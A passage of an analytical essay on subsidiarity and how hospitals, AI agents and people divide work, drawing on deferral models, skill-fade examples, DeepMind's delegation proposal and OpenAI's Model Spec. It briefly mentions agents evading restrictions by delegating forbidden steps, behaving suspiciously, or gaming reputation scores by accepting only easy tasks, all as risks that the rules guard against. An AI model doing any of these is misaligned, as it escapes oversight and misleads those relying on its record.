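Suppose the superior is a hospital and the subordinate is a nurse who arranges care, with B at 100, α at 0.8, and the other values as before.

| AI's chance of finding the best option | Nurse's effort if the AI decides | Hospital's payoff if the AI decides | Nurse's effort if she decides | Hospital's payoff if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 80.0 | 1.00 | 80.0 |
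| 0.20 | 0.80 | 71.2 | 0.90 | 74.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 70.0 | 0.75 | 72.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 80.0 | 0.63 | 78.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 90.8 | 0.55 | 84.5 |

An AI system that finds the best option half the time leaves the hospital worse off than having no AI system, whether the AI or the nurse decides. The nurse is as skilled as before, but she searches less hard because her findings matter less. Letting the AI decide becomes better than letting the nurse decide once its chance of finding the best option exceeds two thirds, and better than having no AI once that chance exceeds three quarters.

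Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may want an AI system that is less reliable than it could be, so that people keep making an effort. It may even want one with a bias that people dislike, because they will then work harder to avoid its recommendations. A hospital could hardly defend either policy to the patients harmed by the errors. Leaving the AI system out of some decisions would be simpler, and in the example this restores the nurse's full effort. Near-perfect AI removes the problem for the hospital, and in the model the AI then has authority.

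The model assumes that the nurse investigates the options only because she benefits from the choice. A nurse who investigates because she considers it her duty would reduce her effort less. The payoffs in the table are the hospital's, so the patient's interests count only as far as the hospital shares them.

### When an AI system should ask a person

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system either answers a case itself or passes it to an expert, who may be a person or another AI model. The system is trying to minimise errors and the cost of asking. It passes on a case when

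the expert's expected error + the cost of asking < the system's own expected error.

Suppose a hospital's AI system decides whether a patient can safely spend the first night at home alone. Suppose also that asking the ward nurse is as bad as a 3 per cent chance of a wrong decision.

| Patient | System's expected error | Nurse's expected error | Nurse's error plus cost of asking | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
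| Walks well and has been home before | 1% | 5% | 8% | System |
| Became confused yesterday | 30% | 10% | 13% | Nurse |
| Walks well but lives up three flights of stairs | 12% | 10% | 13% | System |

The nurse would make a better decision about the third patient, but the improvement is too small to justify asking her. Adding three points to her error for asking her therefore creates a presumption in favour of the AI system, whereas subsidiarity presumes in favour of the agent closer to the need. Adding the three points to the system's error instead would reverse this. The system would then keep the first patient, at 4 per cent against the nurse's 5, but the third would go to the nurse, at 10 per cent against the system's 15. This is an inference from the formula, and it is about as close as the formula comes to the "rebuttable presumption" that Follesdal describes.

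With several experts, the system chooses the one with the lowest total. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) suggests calculating each expert's total as a weighted error plus a fixed fee. For the confused patient, a specialist who is wrong 4 per cent of the time and has a consultation fee of 12 points would total 16 per cent, so the nurse would still decide. Training such a system can use up a lot of the expert time it is meant to save, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) offers algorithms that need fewer answers from experts during training.

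*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lets the system choose both an expert and what information to give that expert, with a penalty for each. An expert who would do badly alone may then become the best choice. Suppose the daughter would misjudge the confused patient 20 per cent of the time alone but only 6 per cent of the time with the ward's notes, and that asking her adds a penalty of 1 percentage point and sending the notes adds 2. Sending the notes lowers her total from 21 to 9, which beats the nurse's 13. Of all these methods, this one comes nearest to the duty to help in Catholic teaching, because the system supports the closer person and she makes the decision.

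Other recent work deals with experts who change. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) applies the same rule to numerical predictions. Asking an expert is worthwhile if it is expected to reduce the loss by more than the fee. The system learns as it goes, but generally does not find out how the experts it did not ask would have done. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows experts' accuracy and availability to change, and in its hardest test an expert can drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing.

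*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) models an expert whose expected error changes over time, so that a system can take over more cases when a radiologist is tired and hand them back after a break. In an image-labelling test, with simulated experts based on the accuracy of three real people, this method raised the combined accuracy of system and expert from 90.4 to 93.7 per cent, from 91.5 to 93.7 per cent and from 93.9 to 94.8 per cent, compared with an ordinary deferral rule. On chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist working through a week, the average score rose from 0.792 to 0.836 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

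The gains on images were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the three people's real answers, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance. They also warn that a system that rarely consults an expert cannot detect when that expert has recovered, and suggest consulting the expert occasionally to check.

In their experiments, the expert's accuracy depends on the time, not on how many cases the system passes on. They describe a model by Zhang and colleagues that does link accuracy to workload. In that model, performance improves as a person settles into the work and then falls with fatigue. Fatigue is a reason to give people less work, but skills fade without use, which is a reason to give them more.

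### What the deferral rule misses

Suppose a hospital has 100 discharge decisions a week, of which 80 are routine and 20 are hard. Its AI system gets 2 per cent of the routine decisions and 30 per cent of the hard ones wrong. A nurse in good practice gets 4 per cent of the routine decisions and 10 per cent of the hard ones wrong. Ignoring the cost of asking, the deferral rule assigns the routine decisions to the AI system and the hard ones to the nurse, and the expected number of errors is 3.6 a week.

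Now suppose the nurse needs 40 decisions a week to keep her skill. With only 20, her error rate on hard decisions rises by one percentage point a week. The hospital could prevent this by giving her 20 routine decisions as well. She is slightly worse at those than the AI system, so the practice adds 0.4 errors a week, and the total stays at 4.0.

| Week | Errors that week, best choice for each case | Total so far, best choice for each case | Total so far, with practice |
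|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| 21 | 7.6 | 117.6 | 84.0 |
| 52 | 7.6 | 353.2 | 208.0 |

The totals are equal after five weeks, and from the sixth week, making the best choice for each case gives the worse total. By week 21 the nurse is no better than the AI system at hard decisions, so there is no longer any reason to ask her. Every choice was correct given her skill at the time. Tracking her skill more accurately would not help, because the system would only learn sooner that it should stop asking her.

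If practice adds k errors a week, and lost skill adds g more errors with each week that passes, total errors with and without practice are equal after 1 + 2k/g weeks. In the example, k is 0.4 and g is 0.2, so this takes five weeks. If the nurse's skill faded ten times more slowly, it would take 41 weeks, and a manager whose results are judged every three months would have no reason to allow practice. The hospital could correct the rule by crediting the nurse for practice, subtracting a little over two percentage points from her expected error on 20 routine decisions a week, but someone would have to estimate how quickly her skill fades.

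*The Capability Transfer* (2026) uses equations by Caosun and Aral that explicitly include the manager's time horizon. A worker's skill moves towards her full potential multiplied by the share of work she does without AI, so a worker who hands over 60 per cent of her work ends up with 40 per cent of her potential skill. The manager, who decides how much AI to use, discounts the future at 0.33, representing a three-year horizon, while the worker discounts it at 0.10. The manager therefore gives less weight to a loss of skill several years away than the worker who will lose it.

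*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people who choose how much to rely on AI. Skill grows with practice and fades with delegation, and people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do. If the share of delegated work is fixed, skill settles at a single level. For example, if 30 per cent of the work is delegated and fading is twice as strong as learning, that level is 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. If people adjust their reliance, they end up either highly skilled and delegating nothing or unskilled and delegating everything. A small difference in initial skill or reliance can determine which outcome they reach, and beginners are especially at risk of ending up unskilled. AI assistance can improve results at first and make them worse later. A better AI system leads more people towards the low-skill outcome.

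Huang and Vishnoi do not offer their model as a calibrated account of human behaviour, and its results depend heavily on the assumption that someone who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect, while the AI system does not. Working without AI therefore always gives better performance in the long run. Better AI traps more people, but they lose much less performance. Someone who delegates everything to a system with skill 0.5 has a long-run loss of 0.25, but with a system at 0.95 the loss is only 0.0025.

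The invented hospital example has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the nurse starts out better than the AI system at hard decisions. If the system's error rate on those fell to 5 per cent, it would be better at everything, and her practice would be useful only when the system was unavailable. Suppose that, in a week without the system, a practised nurse would make 5.2 errors over all 100 decisions and an unpractised one would make 14. The 40 decisions she needs for practice would all be ones the system handles better, so giving them to her would add 0.8 errors a week even if all were routine. Keeping her in practice would therefore reduce total errors only if the system were down for more than about four weeks a year. Keeping a smaller group of nurses in practice would add fewer errors, and errors during a crisis may matter more than others. But on these numbers, the case for a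 reserve of human skill is weak unless system failures are long or very harmful.

### An attempt to measure subsidiarity

A formula for subsidiarity itself would have to specify how far down a task should go. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016), a doctoral dissertation in computer science at Delft, addresses a related problem with a formal logic for checking whether the rules at one level of government comply with the more abstract rules above them, such as whether national rules on retaining communications data respect the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. King listed subsidiarity as future work because nobody appeared to have given it "a precise measure".

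King thought a measure would need three parts. The first is how abstract a higher level's rules are, and so how much room they leave the lower level. Counting the ways to comply is not enough to determine this, because the count depends on the concepts used to describe them. The second is how much the lower-level systems differ, since a single rule may suit similar systems well enough. The third is whether the lower level has the knowledge to do better. The higher level has to judge the value of this local knowledge without knowing what it is.

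No later work seems to have produced such a measure. The models above supply parts of one for narrow cases. The six-hour gap between the two towns measures how much they differ over one service, and a nurse's expected error measures her ability at one kind of decision. None of the models measures how much freedom a rule leaves to the people below.

King calls subsidiarity a principle of "structural optimisation", which fits the performance reading. On the self-government reading, a formula would also need a weight for the claim of the person who would lose the task. Adding three points to the AI system's error was one way to include such a weight, but none of the models can show that three is the right number. If the hospital sets the number, it also decides how much weight to give the daughter's claim.

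## Rules written for networks of AI agents

Engineers who connect AI agents have to settle the same weights, and most of their methods leave that decision to whichever agent has work to hand out. An early and influential method is the contract net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes it as a decentralised auction. An agent announces a task, others bid according to what they can do, and the announcer awards the task to the most suitable bidder. The hospital's scheduling agent could announce two home visits a day from Friday, collect bids from three agencies and pick one. These steps do not oblige anyone to take a task that attracts no bids, and a daughter who never sees the announcement cannot bid.

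Many of today's orchestrators split a job among sub-agents without an auction, in a way that Tomašev and colleagues call hard-coded and highly constrained. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes the most advanced arrangement in software development as a manager agent that starts work when triggered, delegates to helpers, keeps checking their output and brings people only the decisions that people must make. Someone still has to specify which decisions those are. Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, would let an agent work unsupervised only if its work is easy to check and its mistakes are easy to undo, however good the model is. At Yoon's company, the software firm PostHog, an agent approves code changes, but any change containing a word from a fixed list goes to a human.

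### Tasks that an agent can hand over

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much fuller proposal in February 2026. It covers delegation from people to AI agents, between agents, and from agents to people. The paper contains no experiment, so it is unclear whether the parts of the design work together.

The paper lists eleven attributes of a task without ranking them. Five bear most directly on who should get the task. The other six (complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, resources and constraints) matter more for planning and price. The last column of the table applies the attributes to the ward, which the paper does not discuss.

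| Attribute | Meaning | Effect on the handover | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | How much harm a failure would do | Closer monitoring, short-lived permissions and sometimes human approval | A missed visit may leave the patient unable to reach the toilet. |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the effects | Explicit confirmation and tighter limits before an irreversible step | The hospital can cancel a provisional booking but cannot undo a fall. |
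| Verifiability | How easily someone can check the result | Automatic checks if it is easy, trusted agents or costly oversight if it is hard | A log shows when the carer arrived but not how gently she washed the patient. |
| Subjectivity | How far success is a matter of preference | A person says what is wanted and gives repeated feedback | Only the patient knows whether she is comfortable with a carer. |
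| Contextuality | How much background, often sensitive, the task requires | Only trusted agents get tasks that need a lot of it | Choosing a carer may require her medical history, while ordering a bath seat does not. |

Verifiability is especially important because of a rule that the paper calls "contract-first decomposition", under which an agent may delegate a task only if somebody can check the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part can be verified with an available check. For example, "arrange home care" is too vague, so the agent could split it into checkable tasks such as "book two visits a day", "confirm that the agency has a replacement carer" and "record every arrival time".

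The patient's wish to feel safe with whoever washes her is harder to split into parts that can be checked. An agent could substitute something measurable, such as having the same carer six days out of seven, but she might dislike that carer. *How agents can delegate better* (Tomasev and Yadav, 2026), a follow-up for business customers, concedes that a plan in which everything is reliably gradable may not always be possible, and recommends human judgement for the remaining parts. This is a sensible way to use scarce human time, but it gives the daughter a role only where automatic checking fails, so better checking would shrink her role. Under the strict insufficiency test, her role depends instead on what she can do.

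Delegating a task takes extra work, including negotiating, writing a contract, checking the result and computing the plan, so the paper sets a "complexity floor" below which an agent handles short, predictable, low-stakes tasks itself. If briefing another agent and checking its work takes six minutes, a three-minute call to confirm the bath seat is not worth delegating. The floor keeps such a task with whoever already has it. That matches subsidiarity if the daughter has the task, but if the hospital's agent has it, the agent makes the call even though the daughter could.

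### Permissions and blame along a chain

When one agent delegates to another, it should pass on only the access that the smaller task needs. Suppose the daughter lets her assistant read her calendar, see her mother's care plan and spend up to 400 euros. The assistant engages a second agent to compare prices. That agent needs the visit hours, but not the care plan or permission to spend money. If it brings in a third agent, it can pass on no more access than it received. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a digital token that carries its own restrictions, for example permission to read one folder and change nothing. Each holder can add restrictions for the next. They would also limit which permissions an agent may grant to others, since an agent that is good at a task may still be a poor judge of whom to trust with it.

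For high-stakes work, they want permissions that last only as long as the task, with human approval where appropriate. If an agent's reputation score falls suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system should cancel its permissions all along the chain. This resembles conferral in European law, because an agent has only the powers that somebody gave it, but here those powers also shrink with distance from the person who first granted them.

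Responsibility passes in the opposite direction. Suppose the hospital's agent (A) hires a care agency's scheduling agent (B), which fills a gap by hiring from a platform for freelance carers (C). On Saturday no carer comes. A has no contract with C and may not even know that C is involved. Under the proposal, B has to check C's work and pass on signed evidence. A then checks B's work, including whether B checked C properly. If A suffers a loss, it claims from B, even if C was at fault, and B claims from C.

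This works as long as every party has a contract and can pay. The patient who fell on Saturday may have no contract with any of the three, so any claim she has depends on liability law, which the chain does not replace. The proposal tries to protect the person at the start of a long chain with "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask that person for renewed authority. The paper also warns against a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for placing a person in a chain to absorb blame for something they could not control. A discharge manager who has forty AI bookings to approve and time to look into three would be close to that position.

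Long chains also distort what people asked for. In 1938 the management writer Chester Barnard used "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions an employee carries out without question. An AI agent's zone is wide if it follows any instruction that does not trigger a safety filter. If each handover has a 95 per cent chance of preserving the patient's request for the same one or two carers, the chance that the request survives five handovers is only 77 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is permitted but ambiguous, and then to challenge it or ask a person. They add that people who get too many such questions will start approving without reading.

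### Practice for people

The proposal also addresses the problem the invented nurse had, when the best choice for each case left her with too little practice. The paper says a delegation system should "perhaps occasionally" give people tasks it would otherwise have given to an AI agent, so that they keep their skills. For junior staff, it suggests software that tracks what each person can do and assigns work slightly beyond it. The AI agent would provide templates at first and withdraw them as the person improved.

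The Decoder's headline, *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*, is unfair to this idea, because most people learn a profession by doing work at the edge of their ability. But the paper gives no figure for how much practice is enough and does not say who should bear the consequences of the extra mistakes. In the nurse's case, practice added 0.4 errors a week, all of which would have affected patients.

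The practice is meant to keep people able to judge an AI agent's work. Any competent person could do it, so the daughter gets no claim to arrange her mother's care. The AI system also assigns the tasks, and the same paper cites research linking algorithmic management of ride-hailing and logistics workers to stress and worse jobs. A nurse could therefore keep her skill but lose control over her working day.

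Tomasev and Yadav's post of August 2026 leaves the idea out. Its four principles are to verify delegated work, match each task to the cheapest model that can do it reliably, grant minimum permissions and beware of the zone of indifference. The post also says that the DeepMind authors "prove" how delegation involves intelligence, but "prove" is too strong because their paper doesn't include a test.

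### The hospital case as an auction

Suppose the hospital's agent applies the proposal on Wednesday morning. It splits the discharge into transport, equipment, home visits and cover for missed visits. It orders the bath seat itself, because that task is below the floor. It invites bids for the home visits, and both a contracted agency and the daughter respond.

The agent then looks for the best balance among speed, cost, quality, privacy and risk. The proposal thus extends the deferral formula, which weighs only expected error and the cost of asking. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is better on one aim without being worse on another. Several options are usually Pareto optimal, and the choice among them depends on the delegator's preferences. In this invented comparison, each option has a score out of ten on three aims.

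| | Contracted agency | Daughter's choice | Hospital's weights | Patient's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | 4 | 40% | 10% |
| Reliability | 9 | 6 | 40% | 30% |
| Fit with the patient's wishes | 5 | 9 | 20% | 60% |
| Total, hospital's weights | 8.6 | 5.8 | | |
| Total, patient's weights | 6.7 | 7.6 | | |

Both options are Pareto optimal, since each is better than the other on at least one criterion. The agency is the better choice under the hospital's weights, and the daughter is under the patient's. The proposal aligns the weights with the delegator's preferences, and the delegator here is the hospital, because its agent opened the auction. Davies's objection applies again, but now the higher level sets the weights as well as the aim.

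Subsidiarity leads to a different answer because it does not add up the scores. The daughter keeps the task because she can meet the standard that her mother and the nurse agreed on, even though the agency would score higher. The DeepMind proposal has no presumption in favor of the closer agent. It includes preserving human skill among the aims a delegator may count, but the delegator may also give it no weight.

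The proposal and subsidiarity also differ after a task is awarded. Under the proposal, the agent keeps comparing options and may reassign the task when it finds a sufficiently better one. The daughter could win the task on Wednesday, make six calls and lose it on Thursday morning because a new agency had joined the auction. The agent has to account for the overhead of switching, and the paper suggests cooling-off periods to stop tasks moving repeatedly between bidders, but both measures are meant to protect efficiency. Under subsidiarity, she keeps the task until she gives it up, misses the deadline or falls below the standard.

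The auction has a clear advantage for a patient who cares mainly about missed visits. With two visits a day, an agency that misses one visit in twelve will miss more than one a week, while an agency that misses one in fifty will miss about one every three and a half weeks. This patient would be better off with an auction that weighs the options by her own priorities than with a rule that stops once her daughter is good enough. She could get the same result under subsidiarity by handing over the job, but only if someone showed her the figures. Those figures can also mislead. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can improve its reputation by accepting only easy tasks, so an agency that turned down patients on the third floor would look more reliable than it was.

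The two are closer on abandonment. A contract can name a backup agent that takes over automatically if the first fails to prove its progress by a deadline, much like the four o'clock rule. But the backup clause works only after somebody has accepted the task and signed, so it doesn't help a patient whose discharge nobody has announced. The paper also calls for a minimum level of reliability for every user, so that safe delegation does not become a luxury.

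### Agents that answer to different organisations

This kind of auction crosses organisational boundaries, and the hospital's own controls may not apply beyond them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum shared governance that the agents can rely on.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system by itself. This describes the hospital as long as its orchestrator deals only with the hospital's own transport and equipment agents. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, as the hospital, the insurer and the care agencies might on a common booking platform. Each organisation gives up some control, and their incentives can conflict. In open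 environments, agents interact through public infrastructure that has no central authority. The family's assistant would be in an open environment if it contacted the agents of unknown agencies over the internet.

The framework's main argument is that the available controls, and who can apply them, depend on the tier. The hospital can shut down its own transport agent within seconds. It can suspend an agency's agent only if the platform's rules allow this, and it may be unable to do anything about an agent it meets on the open internet. For each risk, the framework identifies who can act and, where no existing body can, describes the gap for policymakers. This resembles a check for abandonment, applied to the controls.

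Much of the DeepMind proposal belongs in the federated and open tiers, because its signed evidence, reputation records and contracts are useful only if many organisations accept them. The two works complement each other because Tomašev and colleagues describe how a handover should go, while the Australian framework shows how few of the necessary controls one organisation can provide alone. Neither settles whether the daughter should come first. The framework is mainly about interactions between AI agents and assumes that an organisation governs at least one of them, so a choice between a relative and an AI agent is largely outside its scope.

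### When a model should act, ask or stop

Developers write their own rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) required an AI assistant and its user to share an understanding of which goals the assistant could pursue, what it could spend or change, and when it had to pause. In one example, the assistant proposed a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before booking a business trip. The assistant had to stay within the agreed scope even if exceeding it seemed to be in the user's interest. Every scope had to include a time when the assistant would stop, and any sub-agents had to work under the same limits and obey the same order to stop.

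OpenAI published a reorganised version of the document on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company still sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

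In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared this version with an older one. Under the new version, a model should check with a person who might not endorse a request on reflection, and seek clarification where it needs it. It may point out that somebody is about to make a mistake, but it should not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as that person's decision. It must support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and must not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step to another agent. One rule, on controlling side effects, became weaker. It used to be root-level, so nobody could override it, but is now user-level, so a user can explicitly set it aside.

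The instruction to inform a person without deciding for her is close to the Catholic duty to help without absorbing. The new Spec also lists human agency as one of its five values. Newsroom America describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By inference, a hospital agent following the Spec would send the daughter its figures on missed visits before offering to book.

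But the chain of command runs from OpenAI through the developer to the user. If the hospital is the developer and the discharge manager is the user, the model doesn't have to follow instructions from the daughter or her mother. Its work affects them, and under the Spec's value of care, the model should attend to their circumstances, but this is weaker than a right to keep the task.

The rules also do more to stop agents from displacing others than to stop them from abandoning people who need help. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously, because OpenAI would otherwise be judging morality on a very broad scale. A model therefore has little licence to take over from a family just because it thinks it knows better. But a model that notices an empty flat and no carer would also have no general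 mandate to arrange help, though it could tell its user. Like Article 5(3), such a rule limits intervention without creating a duty to intervene.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast has, if anything, widened. A model with good character might better handle a family situation that no rule covers, but a hospital can check more easily whether an agent broke a spending limit than whether it acted with care.

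### Rules that software can enforce

A written rule guides a model through training or instructions, and the model may misapply it. The booking system or the bank enforces a permission by blocking any action the permission doesn't cover, regardless of the model's reasoning. The following division is an inference from the DeepMind proposal and OpenAI's documents.

| Rule | What software can enforce | What still depends on judgement |
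|---|---|---|
| Use only the access that the task needs | The booking system rejects a request without the right permission. | Deciding how much access the task needs |
| Stay within the budget | The payment system refuses anything above the ceiling. | Deciding whether the care is worth its price |
| Ask before an irreversible step | The system waits until a person confirms. | Recognising irreversible steps that nobody listed, and reading before confirming |
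| Stop at the agreed time | The permission expires. | Leaving the patient's arrangements in a safe state |
| Do not evade limits by delegating | A sub-agent's permission cannot exceed the delegator's. | Noticing an indirect route, such as persuading a member of staff to place the order |
| Help people to choose for themselves | The system can require the agent to send certain information first. | Nearly everything else |

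Common software did not support all of this when Tomašev and colleagues wrote. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools, gave an agent either full use of a tool or none, with no built-in read-only option. Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents find one another and assign work, accepted a task as finished once an agent marked it finished. The payment protocol AP2 let a person sign a spending limit but did not check the quality of the work and had no built-in way to get the money back. Developers can add the missing controls themselves, at least within one organisation.

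Users can approve a confirmation request without considering it. In its 2025 document, OpenAI warned that too many requests over trivial actions could train users to approve everything. It would be better for agents to ask rarely, when a refusal would still change something. On the ward, for example, asking the patient one question before the first booking is more useful than asking twenty about arrival times.

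Software cannot judge whether the daughter is coping, but it could still enforce a presumption in her favour. The hospital's agent could reserve a provisional place from Wednesday, but would receive permission to confirm it only at four o'clock on Thursday, or earlier if the daughter released the task. If she recorded a booking before then, the agent would never receive that permission. No source here proposes this arrangement, though it needs little more than the expiring, restricted permissions that Tomašev and colleagues describe. It would fail if she had found a carer and forgotten to record it, so the agent should ring her before confirming. She would also need a say over changes to the deadline, because whoever administers the hospital's permissions could otherwise move it to noon on Wednesday.

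## Experiments and surveys on dividing work between people and AI

Whether a presumption in the daughter's favour improves the result depends on what she and the hospital's agent each do well. Experimenters have studied simpler versions of this choice by taking a task that a person and an AI system can both do, such as labelling a photograph, and comparing ways of dividing the cases between them. In most experiments, the AI system gives advice and the person decides every case. In a few, either the person or the AI system chooses which cases to pass to the other.

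If a person and an AI system do better together than the person does alone, the AI system has helped. To find out whether the person has helped too, researchers must also test the AI system alone, and many do not.

### Pairs against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment made it possible to compare the person alone, the AI system alone and the pair. To put different measures on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

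People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But the pairs did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone, so on the measures the experimenters chose, it would have been better on average to use only the stronger one.

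That average combines two opposite results. The pair did better than either alone, by 0.46, when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the AI system alone, by 0.54, when the AI system was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that a single team studied using the same interface and equally accurate AI systems.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
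| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They hypothesise that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI system is wrong. People who know birds would therefore overrule it at the right times, while people who cannot spot a fake review would overrule it at the wrong times. Compared with using the AI system alone, giving a person the final decision led to four fewer correct answers in every hundred on reviews and seventeen more on birds. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, so the results mainly apply to that arrangement.

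Pairs lost 0.27 on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, but gained 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain rests on only 34 results, so it could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Showing people the AI system's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of a task the person and the AI system would each do, too few to settle whether that works better.

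Nearly all of this evidence predates the current generation of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the numbers. It drew 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. This loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it is not clear that pairing has become less effective. More capable models have evidently not been enough to eliminate the loss. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways.

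The figure of 0.35 comes from only 171 results, less than 9 per cent of the total, because the other experiments did not test the AI system alone. Without that comparison, they can show that AI helps people but not whether people improve on what AI does alone. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, so its models are probably older than the ones now in use. If newer models perform better alone, there will be more tasks like the hotel reviews, where AI did better without a person.

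People can still contribute despite these losses. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled the answers of several people and several AI models were more accurate than people or AI models alone, because the two make different kinds of mistakes that partly cancel out. Pooling answers means nobody has to judge whose answer to trust, but it takes several people for each case, which would be hard to justify for a home-care booking.

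### Who should pass cases to whom

When people and AI divide cases between them, each case needs only one decision-maker. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 449 online workers sorted 100 photographs, choosing one of ten labels for each and earning five cents for every correct answer. Some could pass any photograph to an AI image classifier whose accuracy they knew, and they still earned the five cents if it was right.

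For another group, the researchers worked out afterwards what would have happened if the AI system had chosen which photographs to pass to the person. It would have kept a photograph if its estimated chance of being right was at least 71.7 per cent, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise passed it on.

| Who did the work | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could pass photographs to the AI system | 74.0% |
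| AI system alone | 77.0% |
| AI system that could pass photographs to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division between the two | 89.9% |

Being able to delegate improved people's performance so little that the gain could be due to chance. The AI system improved by ten points when it could delegate to people, although they were, on average, worse at the task. Only 3 of the 146 pairings did worse than the AI system alone.

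Reluctance to use AI does not explain the difference. On the easier photographs, people sensibly delegated more as the difficulty rose. On the harder ones, their choices bore no relation to how likely people were to label the photograph correctly. Fügener and colleagues then divided a further 453 people into three groups, all of whom could delegate. One group had no rule. Another was told to keep a photograph only when they were certain of the label, a rule like the AI system's. They followed it and delegated much more, but their accuracy was only about two points higher than in the group without a rule, which could again be chance. In the third group the software enforced the rule, and accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Neither group with a rule was clearly more accurate than the AI system alone.

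People lacked "metaknowledge", the ability to judge what they know. The AI system judged its own accuracy well, predicting that it would label 76.9 per cent of the photographs correctly and getting 77 per cent right. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, the version published in 2022, also concludes that the combination improves only when the AI system delegates. This was a favourable case, however, because an AI system that was often confident and wrong would keep cases it should have passed on.

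This matters for the insufficiency test because somebody has to judge whether the closer agent can cope. It suggests that a hospital should not rely much on asking the daughter whether she can manage. She might say yes and fail, or say no when two phone calls would have been enough. A deadline and a recorded booking are better evidence because they don't depend on how she rates her own ability.

In the same experiment, Fügener and colleagues also varied the threshold for passing a photograph to a person from 65 to 81 per cent. A higher threshold sends more photographs to people, yet accuracy stayed above 84 per cent throughout. The experiment cannot show whether this holds for other tasks, but if it does, an organisation could give people more of the work without losing much accuracy. A hospital could do this to keep its nurses in practice.

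Nobody in that experiment experienced being managed by the AI system, because its choices were only a calculation. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) studied that experience in *Human-AI Collaboration*, with 196 people and again using photographs. Their AI system also learned to predict how confident people would be about each photograph, and passed a photograph on when the person's predicted confidence was higher than its own. One group knew that an AI system had chosen their photographs, a second group had photographs chosen the same way but wasn't told, and a third worked on photographs chosen at random.

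Both groups with selected photographs labelled more of them correctly and were more satisfied with the task than the third group. People and the AI system together also did better than either would have done alone. Knowing about the AI system made no difference. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvement to self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do the task.

The system gave people photographs they were likely to get right, and most people prefer work they can do. A human supervisor who assigned the same photographs might have pleased them as much, so the result is weak evidence that people like having an AI manager. Selecting tasks could also make people like their work less. If a hospital's AI system handled every routine discharge and sent a nurse only confused patients and family quarrels, she might hate the work even though it was valuable.

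People can learn to delegate better if they know more about the AI system. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, cites evidence that showing people where an AI system tends to make mistakes gives them a more accurate picture of it and improves the team's results. But Fügener and colleagues found that people also misjudge their own abilities, and learning about the AI system doesn't address that.

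### Managers who consider the worker

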